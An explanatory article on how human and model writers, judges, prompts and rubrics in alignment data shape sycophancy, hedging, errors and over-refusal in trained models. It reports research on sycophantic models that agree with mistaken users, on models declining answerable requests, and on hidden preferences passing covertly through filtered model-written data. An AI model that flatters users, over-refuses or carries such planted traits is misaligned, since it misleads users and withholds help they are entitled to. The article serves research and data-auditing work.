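# Human-written and model-labeled data in alignment training: which behaviors come from the annotators and which from the prompts

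## Writers, judges and prompts in alignment data

Alignment training adjusts a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next word of a text, so that it answers requests the way its developers want. The training data consist of prompts, answers, and judgments about which answers are better. People supplied most of the answers and judgments for the early chat models. Models now supply many of them, and the exact balance of human and model preferences behind the latest systems is unknown, as Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When a trained model shows an unwanted habit, its developers may want to know whether the habit came from the people or models that wrote or judged the answers, or from the kinds of requests in the data.

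Suppose a training set includes a prompt in which a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks whether to take the ones left over from last winter. A contractor answers no, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not work on viruses. A chat model writes a longer answer that opens with sympathy and mentions only near the end that antibiotics are unlikely to help. The developers can use either answer in a demonstration, which is a prompt with an answer that the model in training learns to imitate. They can also ask a judge which answer is better. Another contractor picks the short answer, and a model picks the long one. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The prompt has now produced two possible demonstrations and two preference pairs with opposite labels, and a person contributed to all of them,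 if only by writing the prompt.

An answer's writer is the person or model that wrote it, and a judge is the person or model that chose between two answers. The annotator source of an answer or label is the kind of writer or judge that produced it, human or model.

The trained model could show four behaviors when it answers a question like the one about antibiotics. A factual error is a false statement, such as a claim that antibiotics kill cold viruses. Hedging is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", and it is a fault when it suggests more doubt than the matter warrants. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when the situation calls for correction or disagreement. A refusal declines the request, and an over-refusal declines a request that the model should answer, for instance by saying only that it cannot discuss medicine. One reply can show more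 than one of these, since a model that confirms the user's mistaken belief about antibiotics is both wrong and sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim does not deserve it.

### The stages of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The developers train the pretrained model on demonstrations so that each word of the answer becomes more probable given the prompt and the words before it. The model learns the style of the answers as well as their content. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with answers from a team of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

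Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. A judge often ranks more than two answers at a time. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine per prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert points out that the preferred answer may be wrong, because it only has to beat the others shown, and they may all be wrong too.

A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r, and its training usually rests on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

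P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point for A gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns a high probability to the judges' labels. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change nothing. The developers then let the SFT model answer further prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 customer prompts for this last step, without any human answers or labels. The choice of those prompts could still affect the result.

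Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, keeps the pairs and the formula but needs no separate reward model. In place of r(A) it puts a quantity that depends on the model in training:

β · log(π(A) / π_ref(A))

Here π(A) is the probability that the current model gives to answer A, π_ref(A) is the probability under a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model, and β is a constant that controls how far π may move from π_ref. Fitting the labels raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

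In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the preferences or scores that people would otherwise supply. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a general-purpose model instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and measured how likely it was to answer "1" or "2". They did this twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because models tend to favor a response for its position. This produced a graded label, say 0.6 to 0.4, whereas the human label in their comparison was a choice of one response or the other. In a variant called direct RLAIF, the model scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. They estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

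### What "human data" runs together

RLAIF and the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are named only for who judges the answers. InstructGPT's "human preferences" came from contractors who judged answers written by OpenAI's models. The prompts came mostly from customers, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for judging. At least five things can vary in how a preference pair is made: where the prompt came from, who wrote the answers, which answers the judge saw, who the judge was, and what rubric (written instructions) the judge followed. Any of these could introduce over-agreement with users.

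The prompt distribution is the mix of kinds of requests in a dataset and their proportions. If hardly any prompts contain a mistaken belief, the dataset will contain few corrections, however careful the writers are. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was why InstructGPT went along with false premises. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Too many prompts from well-informed users could do similar harm. A good answer to a true claim agrees with it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

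Writers can produce the same habit through demonstrations. A contractor who believes antibiotics work for colds will agree with a user who believes the same, and a chat model that tends to give way to users will do so across thousands of answers. SFT trains the new model to copy either kind of answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. In every case the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training, so preference judgments are very unlikely to have been the main cause in these models. It is harder to tell how much the writers contributed, because SFT introduces new prompts and new answers together, and the pretrained models already scored between 41% and 78%.

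One writer can produce many answers to a prompt, so which answers reach the judge depends on which ones the developers choose to compare. If both answers say that antibiotics cure colds, even an expert judge can only choose the better-phrased one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) formalize this point in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*: on a given prompt, only a comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can raise or lower the reward for agreement relative to correction.

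That analysis takes each prompt separately and lets the reward function assign any score to any answer. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so a consistent difference between the candidate answers can affect how it responds to quite different requests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a method called delta learning, which builds preference pairs from the answers of models with a clear gap in capability. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined a set of such pairs in which Qwen3-32B had written every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The labels depended only on which model wrote the answer, and no judge compared them. After DPO on these pairs, an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters abandoned correct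 answers under pressure from the user 35% of the time, up from about 12% after SFT. With the same prompts and answers but the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%. Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model giving in to a user's mistaken objection, so the habit evidently came from the contrast between the two writers. It is unclear which features of the text were responsible, because reversing the labels also pulled the trained model toward the weaker writer's answers in every other respect.

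When one answer in a pair agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the judge may still choose the one that agrees. Shapira and colleagues consider two reasons why a person might do this. The agreeing answer can feel more supportive, or the judge can share the user's misconception. They conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but their experiments do not test this. Lambert reports the same concern, which he credits to John Schulman, and adds that writing and judging are hard to separate in a live conversation because someone has to pick an answer before the next turn can begin. The conjecture complicates any comparison of human and model judges, because a model usually judges answers to prompts that someone else wrote. When a model replaces people who were judging answers to their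 own prompts, the change affects both who judges and whether the judge wrote the prompt.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the rubric while keeping the prompts and the judge the same. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning with another model as judge. For each of twenty values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they had a model write one rubric that emphasized the value and one that emphasized its opposite. The request for the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, yet the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. Models trained under the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases on average, compared with 36.93% under the opposing ones. The candidate answers also differed between rubrics, because in reinforcement learning the model being trained writes them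 and its answers change as it learns. The researchers had chosen the twenty values as likely to produce this effect. With twenty random values, the differences went in both directions.

Human judges work under rubrics too. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward epistemic humility (candor about the limits of one's knowledge), and they suspected that this instruction was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences from people in five countries, asked annotators to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric. Both datasets contain human judgments, but if models trained on them behaved differently, the difference might come from the instructions.

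### The question

The question for each of the four behaviors is whether it would change if someone else had answered or judged the same prompts. Rewriting keeps the prompts but has a different writer answer them. Relabeling keeps the prompts and the candidate answers but has a different judge choose among them. Removal drops a whole source from the mixture, along with its prompts, so a change in the trained model could come from losing either the annotators or the prompts.

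*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) expresses the difference between human and model judges in symbols. Let g(A, B | x) be the probability that a human judge prefers answer A to answer B on prompt x, and let g̃(A, B | x) be the same probability for a model judge. The model's labels are biased relative to human labels wherever the two probabilities differ. One can compare writers in the same way, using the probabilities that a person and a model would write answer A to prompt x.

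Both probabilities depend on x, so the effect of the judge depends on the prompts. Suppose, with invented figures, that when the user is mistaken, human judges pick the answer that agrees with the user in 60% of pairs and a model judge does so in 40%, and that their choices are otherwise alike. In a dataset where mistaken users account for a fifth of the prompts, replacing the human judges with the model lowers the share of all labels that favor agreement by 4 percentage points. In a second dataset, where they account for one prompt in a hundred, the share falls by only 0.2 points, and the trained model may show no difference. An experiment on the second dataset could therefore show no effect of the judge, but that result would not carry over to the first.

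InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so replacing one contractor with another would also have changed roughly a quarter of the labels. A model judge that disagrees with a human judge on a quarter of the pairs therefore disagrees no more than a second contractor would. Its disagreements would change how a trained model treats mistaken users only if they leaned in one direction, for instance toward answers that agree with the user.

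## Finding out who wrote and judged each example

Rewriting and relabeling both replace one annotator source with another, so developers first have to know which source they have. They can check their logs for their own data, but for public data they depend on documentation, which is often sparse. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

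Some older and smaller datasets have better documentation. Anthropic described its helpfulness and harmlessness data, known as HH-RLHF, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the site's voting procedure. Community Alignment is the five-country dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The table also includes InstructGPT's comparisons.

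| Dataset | Origin of prompts | Writer | Judge | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | The crowdworker who wrote the prompt | Pick the more helpful and honest answer, mostly by intuition |
| HH-RLHF, red-teaming part | Crowdworkers trying to draw out harmful answers | Anthropic's models | The crowdworker who wrote the prompt | Pick the more harmful answer |
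| InstructGPT comparisons | Mostly customers | OpenAI's models | Contractors | OpenAI's written instructions |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | Two models that the site selects | The visitor who wrote the prompt | Four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad |
| Community Alignment | Preset prompts and annotators' own | Models | Paid annotators in five countries | Follow your own opinion |

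In every row, models wrote the answers and people chose between them. Most "human preference" data is like this. A developer who used the preferred answers from any of these datasets as demonstrations would be training on model-written text.

Models can also influence which answers people see. For about 52,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, a model wrote several answers, usually 16, and a reward model picked the ones to show. Anthropic had trained that reward model on its crowdworkers' earlier choices. In Community Alignment, a model wrote three of the four opening candidates together, with instructions to make them represent diverse values. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

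The instructions given to judges matter as much as who the judges are. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that did not work. If a model trained on these choices invents links, it may be because nobody asked the judges to click on them. In the red-teaming part, the selected answer is the worse one, so anyone training a harmless model has to reverse the label. The two parts also use different prompts, and their judges came from the same pool, so a difference between models trained on one part or the other would reveal little about the judges.

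In some preference pairs, neither a person nor a model chose directly between the two answers. For UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, a model rated each answer individually. Lambert explains that its pairs match the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The Olmo 3 pairs described earlier don't use ratings either.

### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Developers can accurately document whom they hired and still be wrong about who wrote the answers, because hired workers may use a chatbot. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed. It flagged 21 of the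 46 new summaries, or 15 under a stricter threshold, so they estimated that 33–46% involved a chatbot. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that involved no pasting. With so few summaries, the 95% interval around the lower estimate runs from 20% to 45%.

The same group repeated the task a month later on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to different deterrents. The estimated share using a model was 27.6% with no deterrent and 15.9% when the researchers asked workers not to use one and showed the abstract as an image. The researchers identified 31 users from stronger evidence, such as an impossibly fast answer or text left over from ChatGPT's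 web page, and only 11 of them admitted it. A vendor's assurance that its workers wrote everything themselves is therefore weak evidence if the vendor only asked them.

Newer figures vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a model, who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. This caught 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. Another study from the same summer, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants and found that about 9% had probably used AI or some other outside help. The drop from a third to under a tenth on Prolific may not be a real decline,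 since the task and the detection method both changed. The earlier task, summarizing an abstract, resembles writing demonstrations more than an opinion survey does, because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot.

Hidden model use would make human and model writers look more alike than they are. Suppose a share c of the supposedly human answers came from the same model as the comparison set, and that the trained model's behavior changes in proportion to the mixture. Then

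measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

If workers used chatbots to write 35% of the examples labeled human-written, a true gap of 10 percentage points in factual errors would appear as 6.5 points. If they used chatbots mainly for hard prompts, the gap could shrink most on the questions where errors are common.

Judges are harder to check than writers, because a judge can ask a chatbot which of two answers is better and then click a button without pasting anything into the form. The only trace might be that they copied both answers out of the page. Researchers seldom look closely even at free text. In the survey in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text had noticed model-generated responses, and only five of those 44 had used an automated detector.

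### What models inherit from people and from each other

Model judges may not be independent of human ones, because a chat model's own preference training may have used human choices, as InstructGPT's did. Relabeling a human-labeled dataset with such a judge compares one group of people with a model trained partly on an earlier group's choices. If both favor answers that agree with the user, relabeling will show no difference, even though human choices may have produced the habit.

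Models are also trained on data made by other models. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) sorts this data into labels, preferences, instructions, simulated conversations and free text, and describes how each type can be used to produce the others. A single dataset may therefore depend on the output of several generations of models.

A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that aren't visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction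 about owls. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl. Cloud and colleagues concluded that this works only if the teacher and student share a base model (the pretrained network before fine-tuning), but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

How much this matters for ordinary training is disputed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network instead of changing all its weights. They also found that changing the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) could weaken the effect. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Feng and colleagues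 partly confirmed the dependence on LoRA. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student named cats 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA update and 3% with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference once they supplied far more data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise reports transfer without LoRA, using a stronger way of giving the teacher its bias.

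A variant called phantom transfer is closer to alignment data. A teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. Filters then remove every answer that mentions the subject. Student models from other families can still pick up the preference. This may be less mysterious, because later work found faint traces of the preference that people and models can often spot by reading the data.

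Such traces are much easier to find when the teacher model is known. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and subtracted the vector of an unbiased answer to the same prompt. They averaged these differences over the dataset and looked for the topics closest to that average. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the method scored 0.83 when the unbiased answers came from the same teacher model. It scored 0.46 when they came from other models, partly because the teacher's ordinary style no longer canceled out. If a dataset is labeled only "synthetic", without naming the teacher, researchers can't run the more accurate version of this test.

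Judges can also pass on traits. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, showed that a judge's liking for an animal could reach a student with the same base model through the judge's choices between number lists the student had written. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained students using only a judge's scores for the students' lists of numbers or invented words. They compared pairs of training runs that began with the same weights and prompts but used judges that preferred different animals, though the candidate answers also diverged as the students learned. They detected transfer in 17 of 46 usable settings. The shifts were small, and they found no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced students in some settings.

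"Model-written" is too coarse a category for comparing annotator sources. Two models can write equally good answers to the same prompts and still affect a student model differently, especially if one of them shares the student's base model. An experiment with one model writer measures the effect of that model, which may not hold for others.

### Labels that people make up on the spot

Human labels raise a different problem when the judge had no real opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 models, one person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and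 0 to a reworded version. Overall, 16.7% of the ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms participants rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, so the inconsistency was not random noise that would average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent participants, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

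That figure concerns ratings of prompts. The share of preference pairs that would change could be quite different, since choosing between two answers is often easier than rating one item on a 100-point scale. Removing the same number of people at random would also flip some majorities. And someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which might explain part of the link between consistency and severity. The paper acknowledges that it is still unknown whether the filtering produces better reward models. Still, the result means that "human judges" can give noticeably different verdicts on the same prompts depending on which people a developer keeps.

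The date of a judgment may matter too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards for chatbot answers have risen over time. If so, votes from 2023 and 2026 are not interchangeable, even when the same site collected them.

### What to record and how to check it

Most of these problems are cheap to record at the time and expensive or impossible to reconstruct later. For each example, a developer who wants to separate sources from prompts would need:

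- the prompt's author, origin and date
- the writer of each answer, with an anonymous identifier for a person, or the exact version, base model, system prompt and sampling settings for a model
- any later edits to the answer, and who made them
- the number of answers generated, and the rule or model that selected the candidates
- the judge's identity in the same detail, and whether the judge also wrote the prompt
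- the full rubric, including whether it asked for the better or the worse answer
- the original judgment, with ties, ratings, strength of preference and the order of the answers
- the platform, the date of the judgment, and copying and pasting events for human work
- every filter that removed examples afterwards

When these records are missing or doubtful, a spot check can show whether a source label is reliable. The sample should be random within each batch of work from one platform, task and period, because an average over MTurk and Prolific would hide any difference between them.

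For human-written answers, the most useful evidence of who wrote them is a record of the worker copying the prompt and then pasting in a passage from elsewhere. Xu and Malkin counted only passages of at least ten words. A single copy or paste is weak evidence, since 30.7% of their participants did one or the other at some point. Blocking pasting removes this evidence and may not help. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

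Older datasets seldom have keystroke logs, so the check must rely on the text. General-purpose detectors are a poor choice. In Veselovsky and colleagues' MTurk study, one recognized only six of ten summaries known to be ChatGPT's, while a classifier trained for that task was right 99% of the time on its test set. The classifier's accuracy depended on having human summaries from before ChatGPT and on knowing which chatbot the workers were likely to use.

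No detector is perfect, so the share of flagged answers needs a correction. If the detector catches a share s of model-written answers and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

estimated model-written share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

To use invented figures, if a detector catches 80% of model-written answers, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 12% of a batch, the estimated share of model-written answers is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. Small samples add uncertainty even with a perfect detector. If it finds no model-written answers among 100, the true share could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

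To check answers attributed to a model, one can rerun the recorded version with the same settings and see whether the new answers resemble the old ones. The simplest test for judges is to show them a few pairs again some days later, with the answers in the opposite order. A judge who often prefers a different answer the second time may be guessing or choosing by position. The test works on both people and models, although a model that gives the same verdict every time could still be biased.

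If a batch fails, the developers should label it "source unknown", whatever the vendor called it. If they then leave it out of the human side of a comparison, they need to remove the same prompts from the model side. Otherwise the two sides will differ in their prompt distributions as well as their annotators.

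## Designing a comparison that changes only the source

Once developers know who wrote and judged each example, they might drop one source, retrain the model and see whether the behavior changes. Suppose they suspect that crowdworkers' preference pairs taught a model to flatter users, and a version trained without those pairs flatters less. Dropping the pairs removed both the crowdworkers' choices and their prompts, so either may have been responsible. The prompts may have included nearly all the requests for feedback on poems and business plans. If a model had judged the same pairs, the flattery might have been just as common.

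Removing part of a dataset can still suggest which part to study. Blank and colleagues first did this with the Olmo 3 preference data. About half of it consisted of the Qwen pairs described earlier, and for most of the rest, GPT-4.1 had picked out better and worse answers from 23 open models. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase in sycophancy, while training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a larger increase than the full dataset. This drew attention to the Qwen pairs without explaining their effect, since the two parts differed in both their writers and their method of labeling. Blank and colleagues then kept the prompts from the Qwen pairs, had nine models write new answers, and trained 15 models on different pairings of writers. The trained models tended to give in to users more when the writer of the preferred answers was much more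 sycophantic than the writer of the rejected ones. Because the prompts were the same throughout, they could not explain the differences.

### Relabeling and rewriting

Relabeling tests the effect of the judge. Lee and colleagues compared human and model judges this way in 2023. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues took 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash choose between the same answers. Swapping judges can affect a trained model only through the pairs on which the two judges disagree.

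Each visitor had also written the prompt whose answers they judged, while Gemini had not. A third set of labels could come from people who did not write the prompts. Comparing these labels with the visitors' would show the effect of judging answers to one's own prompt, and comparing them with Gemini's would show the effect of using a model.

Replacing the answers while keeping the prompts tests the effect of the writer. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2-1B on two public sets of harmless demonstrations, Dolly and Alpaca, and measured how often it then carried out harmful requests. They also had the model answer the same prompts itself and trained it on those answers. With both sets of prompts, it carried out far fewer harmful requests after training on its own answers than after training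 on the originals.

People wrote the original Dolly answers, but an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, although Fraser and colleagues describe both as human-written. The experiment therefore replaced human writers with a model only on the Dolly prompts. On the Alpaca prompts, it replaced one model with another. The new answers in both sets came from the model being trained, which had little to learn from text it could already produce. Fraser and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the original answers being new to the model. To compare human and model writers, an experiment would need model-written answers from a different model, so that both sets are new to the model being trained.

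### Crossing judges with prompt sets

Developers often have one dataset with human labels and another with model labels, and each comes with its own prompts. Call the prompt sets A and B, and let y(judge, prompts) be how often a trained model shows some behavior, such as sycophancy. The datasets as shipped provide only y(human, A) and y(model, B). To separate the judges from the prompts, the developers also need a model to label A and people to label B, and then a training run on each. This is a two-by-two design. The following rates are invented:

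| | Prompt set A | Prompt set B |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 30% | 18% |
| Model judge | 26% | 17% |

The judge effect, averaged over the prompt sets, is

½ [(y(human, A) − y(model, A)) + (y(human, B) − y(model, B))] = ½ (4 + 1) = 2.5 points

The prompt effect, averaged over the judges, is

½ [(y(human, A) − y(human, B)) + (y(model, A) − y(model, B))] = ½ (12 + 9) = 10.5 points

The interaction is the amount by which the judge effect differs between the prompt sets:

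(y(human, A) − y(model, A)) − (y(human, B) − y(model, B)) = 4 − 1 = 3 points

The datasets as shipped differ by 30 − 17 = 13 points, the sum of the judge effect and the prompt effect. A developer who had only those two datasets might attribute the whole gap to human judges, although they account for 2.5 points of it. Having people label B and a model label A would be even more misleading. The human-labeled dataset would then produce 8 points less sycophancy (18% against 26%), even though human labels raise the rate on both sets of prompts.

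The split into 2.5 and 10.5 comes from averaging over the two possible orders of change. Starting from the human-labeled A, changing the judge first gives a drop of 4 points, and then changing the prompts gives a drop of 9. If the prompts change first, they give a drop of 12 points and the judge gives a drop of 1. When the interaction is large, reporting the judge effect on each set is more informative, because a developer whose users resemble those in A should expect a change of about 4 points from a new judge.

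If different models wrote the answers in A and B, the "prompt effect" in this example also includes the effect of the candidate answers. Having the same models answer both sets of prompts would remove that difference. The formulas also work for writers, with y(writer, prompts) in place of y(judge, prompts). Testing every combination of two writers, two judges and two sets of prompts would need eight training sets.

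Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much an incomplete comparison can mislead. They had four families of open models judge one another's answers and tested whether each judge favored its own family, though no judge saw its own answers. Every judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, with the answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. They write the support that judge family j gives to answers from family c as

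P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

where μ is the overall average, a_j belongs to the judge, b_c is the general strength of the answers, and γ_jc is extra support specific to that combination. One might measure a judge's bias by subtracting its support for other families from its support for its own. But the result contains b_c as well as γ_jc. It made the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all, largely because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues kept the answers' family fixed and compared judges, the bias was 7.6 points for both. They studied verdicts, not models trained on them, but a comparison of two datasets as shipped has the same flaw, with the prompts in the role of the answers' strength.

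### Mixtures of sources

Most training sets combine several sources, and the trained model's behavior may not be a weighted average of what each source would produce alone. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They built 11 training sets on the same questions, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained models with SFT alone and with SFT followed by DPO, reinforcement learning or both.

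The models sided with the more common group more often than its share of the data. The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with reinforcement learning, and it largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The training data also shifted the models' answers to questions it did not cover, but by less, and the shift leveled off when one group's share passed about 70%. The two sets of answers stood for different groups of people, not for human and model writers. But the result casts doubt on the earlier formula for hidden chatbot use, which assumes that behavior changes in proportion to the mixture. If chatbots wrote 35% of the supposedly human answers and the trained model exaggerates the majority, the measured difference between the sources would shrink by less than 35%.

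Liu and colleagues also trained models that already leaned toward one group. A further round of SFT on balanced data could remove the preference, but DPO on balanced data left it mostly in place. Removing a strong preference with DPO took a clear majority of opposing answers. All the runs in a comparison of judges should therefore start from the same SFT model. If relabeling has little effect, the judges may still differ in ways that would have mattered with a different starting model.

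Driss and colleagues found a different departure from simple addition. They trained reward models on a mixture of human and Gemini labels, using a small, high-quality target set to learn a weight for each example. The weighted mixture outperformed both human labels alone and the same mixture with equal weights. The benefit of the model labels therefore depended on how much weight each one received.

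A direct way to study a mixture is to keep the prompts fixed and vary the share s that the model labels, say 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If the effects add up, the rate will follow a straight line:

y(s) = (1 − s) · y(0) + s · y(1)

On prompt set A in the invented example, that would mean a rate of 28% when the model labels half the pairs. The developers should choose at random which prompts the model labels. If they send it the easy ones and leave the hard ones to people, the effects of the judges and the prompts will again be mixed together, within a single dataset. They should also keep the total number of pairs constant, because adding 50,000 model-labeled pairs to an existing human-labeled set changes the amount of training as well as the source.

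### What else to hold constant

Two sources that supply equal numbers of examples can still have unequal influence if their examples differ in length. Suppose human-written demonstrations average 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and model-written ones average 300. In a mixture with equal numbers of each, the model-written demonstrations receive 75% of the weight if every token counts equally, and 50% if every example does. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on another family of open models, describes how developers can switch from one weighting to the other by accident. A common training library averaged the error over all tokens when it processed two examples together. When it processed them separately to save memory, it averaged within each example first. The Tülu developers generally got better results with equally weighted tokens, but for a comparison of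 sources it matters more that every run uses the same rule.

When one writer's answers are longer, the developers can't match both the number of examples and the number of tokens without changing the answers. They can run the comparison twice, matching examples once and tokens once. Or they can ask the model to match the length of the human answer to each prompt, which tests only whether the writers differ in anything besides length. Someone deciding whether to replace contractors with a model may want to know the total effect, including any that comes from longer answers. Relabeling avoids this problem because both judges see the same answers. If one judge prefers longer answers, that preference is part of the judge effect.

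Every judge must compare the same candidate answers, and the human-labeled and model-labeled sets must keep the same pairs. A person may call a tie where a model picks a winner, and dropping ties only from the human-labeled set would leave it with fewer prompts, so the simplest remedy is to drop those pairs from both sets. DPO on a fixed set of pairs keeps the candidates the same throughout training, whereas in reinforcement learning they diverge as the models learn.

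Human and model judges should also follow the same rubric, with the same examples and the same options for ties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a 3-point gap between opposing rubrics, which is larger than the average judge effect in the invented example. That gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so models should also be compared after the same amount of training. Real swaps often change more than the annotator source, as OpenAI's comparison of human and model feedback on refusals did.

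### How many test prompts and training runs

Even a well-controlled comparison can miss a difference or find one by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of test prompts. If a model shows a behavior in a share p of n independent test prompts, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested each of their models on about 3,300 prompts, and the model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in about 38% of cases. At that rate, the standard error for one model is

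√(0.38 × 0.62 / 3,300) ≈ 0.84 percentage points

For the difference between two models, treated as if they had answered separate sets of prompts, it is

√(0.84² + 0.84²) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

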